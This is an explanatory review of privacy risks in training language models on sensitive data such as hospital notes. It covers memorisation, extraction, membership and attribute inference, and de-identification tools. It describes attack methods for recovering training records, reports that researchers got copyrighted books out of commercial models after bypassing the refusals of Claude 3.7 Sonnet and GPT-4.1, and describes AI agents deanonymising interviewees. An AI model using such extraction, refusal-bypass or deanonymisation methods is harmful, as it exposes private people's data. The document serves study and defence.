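# Learning from sensitive data without exposing or memorising individual records

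## How a trained model can expose the records it learned from

Privacy-preserving machine learning is the study of how to train models on sensitive data without revealing information about particular people. Medical notes, private messages and chatbot conversations are valuable for training because they contain information that public text mostly lacks, such as how doctors document one person's illness over several years. But a trained model can memorise passages from its training text and later output them to a stranger. Researchers have developed two broad types of protection. One changes the data before training by removing names and other identifying details, deleting duplicates, or replacing real records with artificial ones. The other constrains the training itself, either by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the result or by keeping the data where they are and sending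 out only updates computed from them.

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a general-purpose language model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The dataset is 10,000 discharge notes, the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home. Each note is one record, or item of training data. Some patients have more than one note, so the records describe fewer than 10,000 people.

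### How a single note changes the model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Training means adjusting them.

To adjust them, the training software needs a score for how badly the model predicted a record. That score is the loss. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, define it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. For a text of $n$ tokens, that works out as a sum with one term per token:

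$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $w_t$ is the token that in fact came next, $w_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to that token. If a note reads "Ruth Adler, HIV-positive" and the model gave "HIV" a probability of one in a thousand at that point, that token adds about 6.9 to the loss. At a probability of one half it adds only 0.7.

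Training computes a gradient from each record, which shows whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss on that record, and how steeply. The software usually averages the gradients of a small batch of records, adjusts all the parameters slightly, and goes on to the next batch. One pass through all 10,000 notes is an epoch, and fine-tuning often runs for several epochs.

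Most of a note's content also appears in other notes. Thousands of notes train the model to predict "discharged home in stable condition", so deleting one would hardly matter. Only Ruth Adler's notes train it to predict her name next to her diagnosis. Each of these updates is small but recurs in every epoch, and the loss does not distinguish between a useful medical phrase and a private fact. Carlini and colleagues observe that the ideal solution to this training task would be to memorise what follows every opening in the training set.

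When a patient has several notes, the model trains on that patient's data several times per epoch, often on the same words, because doctors copy text from old notes into new ones. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 primary-care patients and examined the passages it reproduced. Of the passages that were both clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

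In a Yale study very close to the hospital example, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 to diagnose disease, using 10,000 inpatient records. For one model, the share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first rose from 48.6% to 54.8%. Fine-tuning also increased copying. When the researchers supplied the first 50 tokens of a training record, the rate at which the model reproduced 30 consecutive tokens of the original rose from 0.00% before fine-tuning to 2.29% after. With 500 tokens supplied, it rose from 7.24% to 28.17%. The 7.24% presumably reflects stock phrases and text repeated from the prompt, since the model had not yet been fine-tuned on these records.

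Across 10,000 outputs, the same model reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the identifying details that US health-privacy law covers. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages and 901 were names, and the researchers' example of a name is a doctor's signature, so the total is not a count of exposed patients.

In the Yale results, stopping training before the model overfitted, meaning that it did much better on its training records than on new ones, limited memorisation but did not prevent it. In a second model, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, while the loss on held-out records kept falling until the seventh, when accuracy also peaked. The memorisation rate was 7.53% at that point and rose to 11.61% by the tenth epoch.

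### Exposure during training and exposure through the model

Suppose the hospital lacks the hardware for training and uploads its notes to a cloud company. *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same case to identify six places where an outsider could get at patients' information. Five expose data directly: the training records and the new cases the hospital later submits for prediction, each before and after preprocessing, and any stored copies. The sixth is the finished model, whose parameters indirectly leak information about the training records.

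The hospital therefore has two separate problems, because the people and companies that run the training may see raw notes, and users of the finished model may recover parts of them. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, a review by Google researchers, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) use "data minimization" to mean limiting what each party can see during processing, and "data anonymization" to mean ensuring that the output, including model parameters, reveals nothing unique to an individual.

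Keeping outsiders from reading the records during training and keeping the trained model from revealing them are separate problems, and solving one leaves the other open. If the hospital trains the model on its own machines, no outsider reads the notes. But if it then puts the model on a public website, a visitor may still be able to extract Ruth Adler's discharge summary. Alternatively, the hospital could send the raw notes to the cloud company and have it train with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change the result. Users of the model would then learn very little about any one patient, provided the limit is tight, but the company's engineers could still read every note in full.

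In federated learning, the data stay on phones or in hospitals, and only model updates are sent out. According to Daly and colleagues, the systems of 2017 to 2020 minimised data without any formal anonymisation. Even the minimisation was incomplete, since a dishonest operator could analyse individual updates to infer private details. Keeping the data in the hospital also does not guarantee that the model's output won't reveal them.

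### Extraction, membership inference and attribute inference

Extraction means getting a model to output text or images from its training data. For example, someone might type the heading of a discharge note with Ruth Adler's name and date of birth, and the model would continue with the real note. Extraction requires memorisation, which is the model's retention of information specific to a training record. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

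Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of this kind of leak on GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on public web pages. They generated a large amount of text with the model, then ranked the samples by measures such as how much the probability GPT-2 assigned them exceeded that assigned by another language model. Of 1,800 top-ranked samples, more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. One contained a person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers. GPT-2 hardly overfits (its training loss was only about 10% below its loss on new text), so the result undercut the common belief that only overfitted models leak.

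A model can output text that matches its training data without having memorised it. For example, if an attacker pastes a sentence into the prompt and asks for it back, the model is copying the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for comparing the training text with similar text from outside the training set, and for claiming extraction only when the model produces the training text with a probability that ordinary predictability can't explain.

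In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, or a good guess at it, works out from a model's behaviour whether that record was in its training data. This can be harmless, since anyone who has Ruth Adler's discharge note already knows that she was in hospital. It matters when the people in the data have something in common. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis.

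The simplest way to test whether a record was in a model's training data is to compute the model's loss on it and answer "yes" if the loss is below a threshold, since training lowers the loss on the records it uses. Stronger methods train reference models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the target model resembles. Researchers often score these attacks by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

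Results vary a lot with the kind of model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran one of the strongest known attacks on models of up to a billion parameters, trained from scratch on web text, and it scored below 0.7 in practical settings. In *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) cite a figure near 0.9 for fine-tuned models. They attribute the difference largely to small, uniform training sets, a description that fits ten thousand discharge notes from one hospital.

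Attribute inference means deducing a sensitive detail about a person from partial knowledge of their record and access to the model. For example, a neighbour who knows Ruth Adler's age, her doctor and the date of her appointment could use the model to infer whether she has HIV. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) formalises this by splitting a record into a known part $v$, a sensitive part $t$ and a label $y$, and measuring how well an attacker with partial information and the model can guess $t$.

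However, an attacker with enough general statistics can often guess $t$ without the model by picking the most common value among people like the target, which statisticians call imputation. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared imputation with model-based attacks using Texas hospital records, with ethnicity as the hidden attribute. For an attacker who had 5,000 similar records, 62% of imputation's 100 most confident guesses were right, compared with 60% for an attack using the model's outputs and 64% for one using its internals. With only 50 records, the figures were 24%, 33% and 50%. The model therefore helped attackers who knew little, but mainly by revealing patterns in the population, which also expose people whose records were never in the training set.

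Showing that a model leaks someone's own record requires comparing people in the training data with similar people outside it. Ronaghi and colleagues did this for six sensitive diagnoses, matching patients on age, sex and number of notes. When the prompt contained only facts such as age, occupation and marital status, the model recovered diagnoses at about chance level for both groups. When it contained the details of an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor, practice), AUC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. These values were 0.29 and 0.32 higher than for the matched patients outside the training data, a difference attributable to training on the patients' notes. The researchers had deliberately restricted the training set to patients with at least one such diagnosis and left the names in, so their figures lean towards the worst case.

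### What an attacker needs

Some attackers see only the text a model returns. Others also see the model's output probabilities, or have its weights, from which they can compute everything else.

| Attack | Text replies only | Output probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Give the start of a record and read the continuation | Generate many candidates and rank them by probability | Do the same offline, with no limit on queries |
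| Membership inference | Estimate the missing probabilities from repeated generations | Compare the loss on the record with a threshold or a reference model | Compute the loss directly; inspect internal activity |
| Attribute inference | Ask for a note about the person and read the diagnosis | Compare the probabilities of each possible value | Look for internal units that track the sensitive value |

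Membership inference is weakest when the attacker cannot see the model's token probabilities. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that most existing methods depend on these probabilities and that many commercial models withhold them. They are not always hard to get, though. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes standard serving software with a setting that returns the probability of each token in the prompt. A hospital that runs its model on such software would want to check that setting.

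Papers use different names for these levels of access. Carlini and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who sees probabilities, as does *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025). *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reserves the term for text-only access and calls access to probabilities "gray-box". A claim that a model resists black-box attacks therefore means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could see.

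An attacker's prior knowledge can matter as much as their access to the model. Ronaghi and colleagues' attacks used only the model's text replies. On average, 4.8% of a generated note matched the target's real notes word for word when the attacker knew only public facts, and 85.6% matched when the attacker had the appointment details and the opening sections of the latest note. Some of the matching text was boilerplate. With the appointment details alone, 36% of the matching tokens came from templates.

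### Where protection can act

The hospital can intervene at four points. Before training, it can change the data by removing names, deleting repeated passages or generating artificial notes. During training, it can cap the size of each gradient and add random noise so that no single note moves the parameters far. It can also choose where training happens, either on its own machines or across several hospitals that share only model updates. Before release, it can test the finished model by attacking it.

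Staab and colleagues point out that protecting data early often guards against later attackers too, while protecting it late requires trusting everyone who handled it before then. If the hospital removes names before uploading the notes, both the cloud company and the model's users get less identifying information, though how much less depends on how thorough the removal was. Noise that the cloud company adds to the gradients protects patients only from the users. Training in-house keeps the notes from the cloud company but doesn't limit what the model reveals in its outputs.

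Testing can reveal a leak in time to stop a model's release, but it doesn't remove any information from the model. A test that finds no leak covers only the attacks the testers tried. Cooper and colleagues note that failure to extract a text is no evidence that it was absent from the training data.

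## What it means for a model to memorise a record

Before the hospital can test its model for memorisation, it has to define the term. Matching text is not enough to show memorisation, because the Yale model reproduced some passages before it had trained on any of the notes. Definitions differ mainly in how they treat text that a model would have produced without training on the record.

### Definitions based on the model's output

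The broadest definition counts a text as memorised if any prompt makes the model output it word for word. Because the prompt can contain the text, this definition can count passages the model was never trained on. Cooper and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data are public, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and it repeated both sets equally often. Carlini and colleagues had noticed this problem in 2020 and disallowed prompts that contain the text.

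Counting text as memorised only if a shorter prompt can produce it, as Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024, doesn't solve the problem either. Using such prompts, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to output the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" and a remark of similar length by the basketball player Jalen Brunson. The model could not have memorised Brunson's remark, because he made it in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

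The most common test fixes the prompt instead. The researcher takes 100 tokens of a training record, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (the suffix). The model decodes greedily, always picking the most probable next token. The test takes little compute and its results are easy to compare across models, but it covers only one output per record.

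Deployed models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can give many different outputs. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how many tries an attacker would need. If a single try produces the suffix with probability $p_z$, a record counts as extractable with $n$ tries and probability $p$ when

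$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n \ge p.$$

One pass through the text is enough to check this, without sampling $n$ times. The pass gives the model's probability for each token of the suffix, and $p_z$ is the product of those probabilities.

In one example, greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right. The correct next token then ranked second, so the model chose another one and never returned to the correct text. Random sampling produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time, so 14 tries would give a better than 90% chance of producing it at least once. Failed tries do little to hinder an attacker when the target is a phone number or a card number, because there are other ways to check whether a guess is right.

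Random sampling can extract far more private messages than greedy decoding. On 10,000 emails from employees of the energy company Enron, greedy decoding extracted 3.07% from the open model Pythia 12B, while the maximum rate under random sampling was 16.07%. With few tries, however, random sampling can extract less than greedy decoding. For the smaller Pythia 2.8B, Hayes and colleagues needed more than 169 tries per email to match the greedy rate when they required 99.9% certainty of success.

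Exact matching also misses copies with trivial changes. A near-verbatim definition accepts any continuation within a set edit distance of the original, usually the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The probability of a near-verbatim copy is then a sum over all the acceptable continuations:

$$p_{z,\varepsilon} = \sum_{v:\ \text{dist}(v,\,s)\le \varepsilon} \Pr(v \mid \text{prefix})$$

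where $s$ is the true suffix and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed (not the epsilon of differential privacy). Computing this sum exactly is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has over a trillion variants with at most two substitutions.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the probability that a model produces a near-verbatim copy of a passage. They keep only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the passage. With a limit of five edits, this method found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 70B that the exact test had missed. For 80% of these passages, the model had no chance of producing the exact text, sometimes because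 of a difference as small as a space after a dash.

For medical notes, this tolerance can be misleading. Some tokenisers group digits in threes, so a ten-digit phone number may take up only four tokens. A model could get the entire number wrong and still pass a test that allows five token edits.

### Completing text that was not in the training data

Applying any of these definitions to outputs alone assumes that a model that produces a long exact passage was trained on it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting text from the training data and retraining.

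Researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and found 151,598 cases in which it reproduced the next 25 exactly. They deleted those 50-token sequences wherever they appeared in the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. In the strictest version, they also deleted every 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, and the new model still completed about 1%.

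Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random selection of the survivors and found a near-duplicate for every one, so these were not original compositions that happened to match. As the filter became stricter, the survivors shifted from texts such as famous quotations towards patterns that a model can continue without having seen the particular text, such as counting in Roman numerals.

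In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 copies of a new text, each with about half its tokens replaced at random. Even a model with half a billion parameters then produced the original word for word, although no copy contained a long stretch of it.

So an exact output doesn't prove that the same string was in the training data, and deleting a string from the data doesn't ensure that the model can't output it. Some researchers go further and call extraction unreliable evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues object that a model trained on near-duplicates of a text has in effect trained on the text. That seems right for most of the 40%, but it doesn't help the hospital much. If the hospital deletes Ruth Adler's discharge summary but keeps a later note that a doctor copied from it with a few changes, the information is still in the data. A model can continue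 a sequence of Roman numerals without having trained on any particular document, but a definition based only on the output would treat that case the same way as the copied note.

### Definitions that compare

Counterfactual memorisation asks what difference the record made. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a record $x$ as

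$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'), x)\big]$$

where $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on a random subset $S$ of the data, and $M$ measures how well that model predicts $x$. The first term averages over models that trained on the record and the second over models that didn't. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses the same definition.

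Zhang and colleagues estimated the score by training 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 models trained on each document and roughly 300 did not. They used the share of correctly predicted tokens as $M$. An announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, a news report about a suspended student 0.28, and an automatically generated article about stock options 0.04. The article about stock options had many near-copies in the data, so removing it made little difference.

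The score depends on what the researcher measures and removes. Suppose a 1,000-token note contains a phone number that takes up ten tokens. A model that learns the number perfectly improves its accuracy on the whole note by at most 0.01, which is less than the score of the stock-options article. To detect the leak, the researcher has to compute $M$ on the digits alone. If Ruth Adler's diagnosis appears in nine other notes, removing one of her notes barely changes the model's predictions. The hospital would need to remove all ten notes at once to detect that the model had memorised the diagnosis.

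Training hundreds of models is also impractical when each one is large. Cooper and colleagues argue for a comparison with unseen text, which needs only one model. The control texts match the training texts in kind and length but date from after the model's training cutoff. A training text counts as memorised only if the model assigns it a higher probability than nearly all the controls. With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest probability among the controls.

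For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, that threshold was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes, since the model can often predict ten tokens of ordinary prose it has not memorised. For 50-token suffixes it was about 0.000009. Under greedy decoding, the model completed 7.54% of the 10-token training suffixes, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%, about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. For 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Short matches are therefore weak evidence of memorisation without controls. The method depends on finding comparable unseen text, which is hard because new articles often quote old ones.

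### Four hard cases

The definitions differ on whether a model has memorised a famous quotation, a software licence with thousands of copies, a phone number in a single record or a count from 1 to 100. For the phone number, suppose that the model, given the text before the number, produces it correctly once in 50 tries but gets one digit wrong when decoding greedily, and that the counterfactual score covers only the digits.

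| Definition | Famous quotation | Licence | Phone number | Count to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some prompt produces it | Yes | Yes | Depends on the permitted prompts | Yes |
| Its own prefix produces it, greedily | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, within five edits | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a wrong number also passes | Yes |
| 90% chance over repeated tries | Yes | Yes | Yes, with 114 tries | Yes |
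| Counterfactual | No | No | Yes | No |
| More probable than matched unseen text | Depends on the test | Yes | Yes | No |

The standard prefix test is a poor measure of privacy here because it flags three harmless texts and misses the phone number. In a real test, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave OLMo-2-1B the first 25 tokens of training documents and found that it completed many of them exactly, especially licences and other boilerplate.

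The two comparative definitions give different results for the licence because they measure different things. The model has memorised the licence text, since it would assign a much lower probability to a newly written licence, but no single copy is responsible. The shortest-prompt test gives no grounds for claiming that the model has memorised Gretzky's quotation, because Brunson's remark also passes. A test based on probabilities might still show that it has.

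The counterfactual definition comes closest to what matters to the hospital, provided that the hospital removes all of a patient's notes together and scores the sensitive details separately. Matched comparison is a more practical substitute.

### Overfitting and facts about a population

Overfitting is measured as an average over the whole dataset, whereas memorisation concerns a particular record. The counterfactual memorisation score, averaged over all documents, is roughly the model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data, which is the usual measure of overfitting. On the web-text dataset C4, Zhang and colleagues' models predicted 44.2% of tokens correctly in training documents and 27.9% in new ones, so the average score was about 0.16. The researchers deliberately trained the models for 60 epochs, although overfitting began at around the fifth.

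An individual score can be large even when the average is small. If a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 100% on one of 10,000 equally long notes, its average training accuracy rises by only 0.005 percentage points. No one would notice a change that small on a chart of training and validation loss.

Learning a fact about a population also differs from memorising a record. As in the experiment with Texas hospital records, general patterns can help an attacker guess a sensitive detail about Ruth Adler even if the model never trained on her notes. Zhang and colleagues compare this difference to the one psychologists draw between semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, and episodic memory, which holds particular events. They want models to have only semantic memory.

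### How much current models reproduce

The best recent measurements come from public text, where researchers can compare a model's output with the original. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. The researchers could make it generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words.

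In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried something similar on four commercial systems, which usually have safeguards against reproducing books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each system a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their refusals.

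| Model and text | Prompt | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 50 tokens | Next 50 exactly, greedy decoding | 0.61% of passages |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 50 tokens | Next 50 within five edits, at least a 0.1% chance per try | 2.57% of passages |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *The Da Vinci Code* | 50 tokens, throughout the book | Next 50 exactly, 95% chance within 100,000 tries | 12.3% of the book |
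| Llama 3.1 70B, *The Da Vinci Code* | 50 tokens, throughout the book | Next 50 more probable than any passage in a matched unseen book | 68.5% of the book |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Harry Potter* | Opening, then requests to continue | Passages of 100 words or more | 95.8% of the book |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Harry Potter* | Same | Same | 76.8% of the book |
| Grok 3, *Harry Potter* | Same | Same | 70.3% of the book |
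| GPT-4.1, *Harry Potter* | Same | Same | 4.0% of the book |

In the OLMo rows, which come from Cooper and colleagues' beam-search experiments, changing only the definition can change the rate fourfold. Rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia articles written after the training cutoff, so chance doesn't explain the increase.

The two figures for *The Da Vinci Code* are further apart because one measures what an attacker could realistically obtain and the other measures what the model has retained. The least probable passages in the 68.5% would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries to produce, which at a thousand tries per second is almost seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison with unseen text and that the model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of tries.

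The commercial results can't be used to rank the systems, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that extracted the most. The models are also now more than a year old. Most of the experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Popular books circulate online in many copies and quotations, and repetition makes extraction more likely, so these rates are weak evidence of how easily a discharge note that exists in a single copy could be extracted.

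## Removing identifying details from the data

A model can't memorise a name that never appears in its training data. The hospital's most obvious precaution is therefore de-identification, the removal or replacement of names, dates and other identifying details before training. But software has to find those details first, and the rest of a note can still identify the patient.

### Redaction, pseudonymisation, generalisation and anonymisation

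Redaction deletes an identifying detail or replaces it with a label. Pseudonymisation replaces the detail with a consistent stand-in, so a reader can still tell that two notes concern the same patient. Anyone who holds the key linking stand-ins to real names can reverse the substitution. Generalisation replaces a precise value with a broader one.

| Technique | How a line about Ruth Adler might read |
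|---|---|
| None | Ruth Adler, 34, of Cambridge, admitted 3 March, discharged 9 March |
| Redaction | [NAME], [AGE], of [PLACE], admitted [DATE], discharged [DATE] |
| Pseudonymisation | Jane Moss, 34, of Ashford, admitted 17 May, discharged 23 May |
| Generalisation | Woman in her thirties, Massachusetts, six-day stay early in the year |

Anonymisation has no row because it is a result, which any of these techniques may or may not achieve. Data are anonymous when nobody can realistically link them to a person. (Another option is to replace whole records with artificial ones.)

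A model that learns how an illness develops needs the intervals between events, and redacting dates destroys them. The software described in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) instead moves all of a patient's exact dates by the same number of days, so a six-day stay remains a six-day stay. However, anyone who knows one true date can work out the others.

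### k-anonymity and l-diversity

Removing names isn't enough to anonymise even a simple table. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). Details like these, which identify people only in combination, are called quasi-identifiers.

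Suppose the hospital wants to release a table of six patients. It drops the names and generalises the ages and postal codes:

| Patient (not released) | True age and ZIP code (not released) | Released age | Released ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Adler | 34, 02139 | 30–39 | 021xx | HIV |
| Patient B | 31, 02141 | 30–39 | 021xx | HIV |
| Patient C | 38, 02138 | 30–39 | 021xx | HIV |
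| Patient D | 62, 02139 | 60–69 | 021xx | Asthma |
| Patient E | 65, 02142 | 60–69 | 021xx | Diabetes |
| Patient F | 69, 02140 | 60–69 | 021xx | Heart failure |

A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least $k$ rows. Here each combination of age band and ZIP code appears in three rows, so the released table is 3-anonymous. A neighbour who knows Ruth Adler's age and address, and that she is in the table, can't tell which of the first three rows is hers. But all three rows list HIV as the diagnosis, so the neighbour still learns hers.

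l-diversity addresses this problem. In its simplest version, it requires every group of rows with the same quasi-identifiers to contain at least $l$ different values of the sensitive attribute. The older group has three diagnoses but the younger one has only one, so the table as a whole is merely 1-diverse. If the hospital removes the age column, all six rows form a single group with four diagnoses, and the table becomes 4-diverse. The neighbour would still do best to guess HIV, and would be right with a probability of one half. Stricter versions of l-diversity therefore also limit how common a single value can be within a group. The hospital pays for the extra protection in lost detail, since a researcher can no longer see that the HIV patients were the younger ones.

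Both definitions require someone to list the quasi-identifiers in advance, which is feasible for a table with five columns. But a discharge note might mention the patient's job, a daughter's wedding and the accident that brought the patient in, and almost every note would have a unique combination of such details. Making each note match several others on all of them would require removing most of the text. Lermen and colleagues similarly argue that k-anonymity was designed for structured databases and doesn't account for attackers who can read text.

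### How a text redactor works

For free text, hospitals use software that looks for identifying passages. A recent example is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Anyone can download it, and it is small enough to run on a laptop, so the notes don't have to leave the hospital. OpenAI (2026) describes how it works in a model card, the document released with a model.

OpenAI first trained a small language model to predict the next token in ordinary text. It then replaced the part that predicts tokens with one that assigns labels, and let the model use the text on both sides of each token. Finally, it trained the model on labelled examples, some from public datasets and some artificial.

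The labels cover eight categories: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, for a token that begins a passage, continues it, ends it or makes up the whole passage. One more label marks ordinary text, so there are $8 \times 4 + 1 = 33$ labels in total. If each word is one token, the correct labels for "Ruth Adler was discharged" are "name, begin", "name, end", "ordinary" and "ordinary".

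In a single pass, the model gives every token a score for each of the 33 labels. Simply choosing the best label for each token could produce nonsense, such as an address that begins and ends but has an unmarked street number in the middle. The software therefore scores whole sequences of labels:

$$\text{score}(y_1,\dots,y_T) = s(y_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(y_t) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} a(y_{t-1}, y_t) + e(y_T)$$

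where $\ell_t(y_t)$ is the model's score for label $y_t$ at token $t$, $a$ scores the step from one label to the next, and $s$ and $e$ score the first and last labels. Impossible steps, such as from "address, begin" straight to "ordinary", are forbidden. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best permitted sequence without trying them all. Other software then deletes or replaces the marked passages.

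Users can adjust the step scores to make the filter mark more or less text. This trades off recall, the share of identifying text that the filter finds, against precision, the share of marked text that is identifying. On PII-Masking-300k, an artificial multilingual benchmark, OpenAI measured 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision.

### What 98% recall would mean for the hospital

If each of the hospital's 10,000 notes holds 20 identifiers, there are 200,000 in total. A filter that finds 98% of them misses 4,000. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance that a note contains at least one is

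$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33,$$

so about 3,300 notes would still contain an identifying detail. In practice the misses would probably cluster. OpenAI warns that the filter is more likely to miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and a patient with such a name could go unprotected in note after note, which is the kind of repetition that favours extraction.

Twenty identifiers per note is a reasonable middle value. The Stanford notes in *TIDE 2.0* (2026) average 7.4, and the discharge summaries that Burkin (2026) used for testing in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* average 59.

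The assumption that recall on the benchmark carries over to the hospital's notes is more doubtful. The benchmark also counts tokens, whereas this calculation counts whole identifiers. On artificial medical consultations and legal questions, OpenAI's own figure fell to 79.5%, though fine-tuning on a tenth of that dataset's training examples raised it to 96.0%. Burkin ran the filter at its default settings on 494 real discharge summaries whose original identifiers had been replaced with realistic fake ones, and it found 28.8% of the fake identifiers. At that rate, the filter would miss more than 142,000 of the hospital's identifiers.

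Different definitions of an identifier probably explain some of this gap. Burkin followed US health-privacy rules, which count a full admission date as an identifier, while Privacy Filter is supposed to mark a date only if it identifies a private person. But the hospital has to follow those rules too, so the lower figure is more relevant for an unmodified filter.

Other tools did far better on the same summaries. Burkin's combination of fixed rules, a clinical model and a general language model running on a single graphics card found 95.3% of the identifiers but missed nearly three per summary. Almost all of these were names that Burkin had inserted where the original records didn't show what kind of detail was missing. The combination found 99.96% of the other identifiers.

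De-identification can work very well on a large scale, but it can miss more identifiers when the notes come from a different source. Hellemans and colleagues describe an external audit of Philter, a rule-based system that the University of California, San Francisco has used on more than 130 million notes. The auditors found no remaining identifiers other than dates, and estimated that shifted dates left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk. When Burkin ran the public version of Philter on nursing notes from another hospital, it found only 91.5% of identifiers. A model that Hellemans and colleagues trained on notes from a Belgian hospital found 98.9% of the identifying text in that hospital's notes, but 87.0% in notes from a general practice. The hospital therefore needs to measure recall on a sample of its own notes before relying on any of these tools.

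Human labels are an imperfect standard for that measurement, because annotators also miss identifiers. Replacing identifiers with realistic stand-ins instead of blanks offers some protection for any that are missed. If every note contains invented names, a reader can't easily tell that a missed "Ruth Adler" is real.

### Identifying people from what is left

Even when every identifier is removed from a patient's record, the record still describes what happened to the patient. In 2026, several researchers tested whether AI agents (language models that can search the web and carry out several steps on their own) could identify people from text or location data that contained no names.

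In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI model asked professionals about their use of AI, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. In 24 of them, the scientist discussed published work. An agent searched for publications that matched the description, and Li checked the highest-confidence matches by hand. Six of the 24 interviews matched a specific publication. Some of these publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee, while others only narrowed the possibilities to a group of co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

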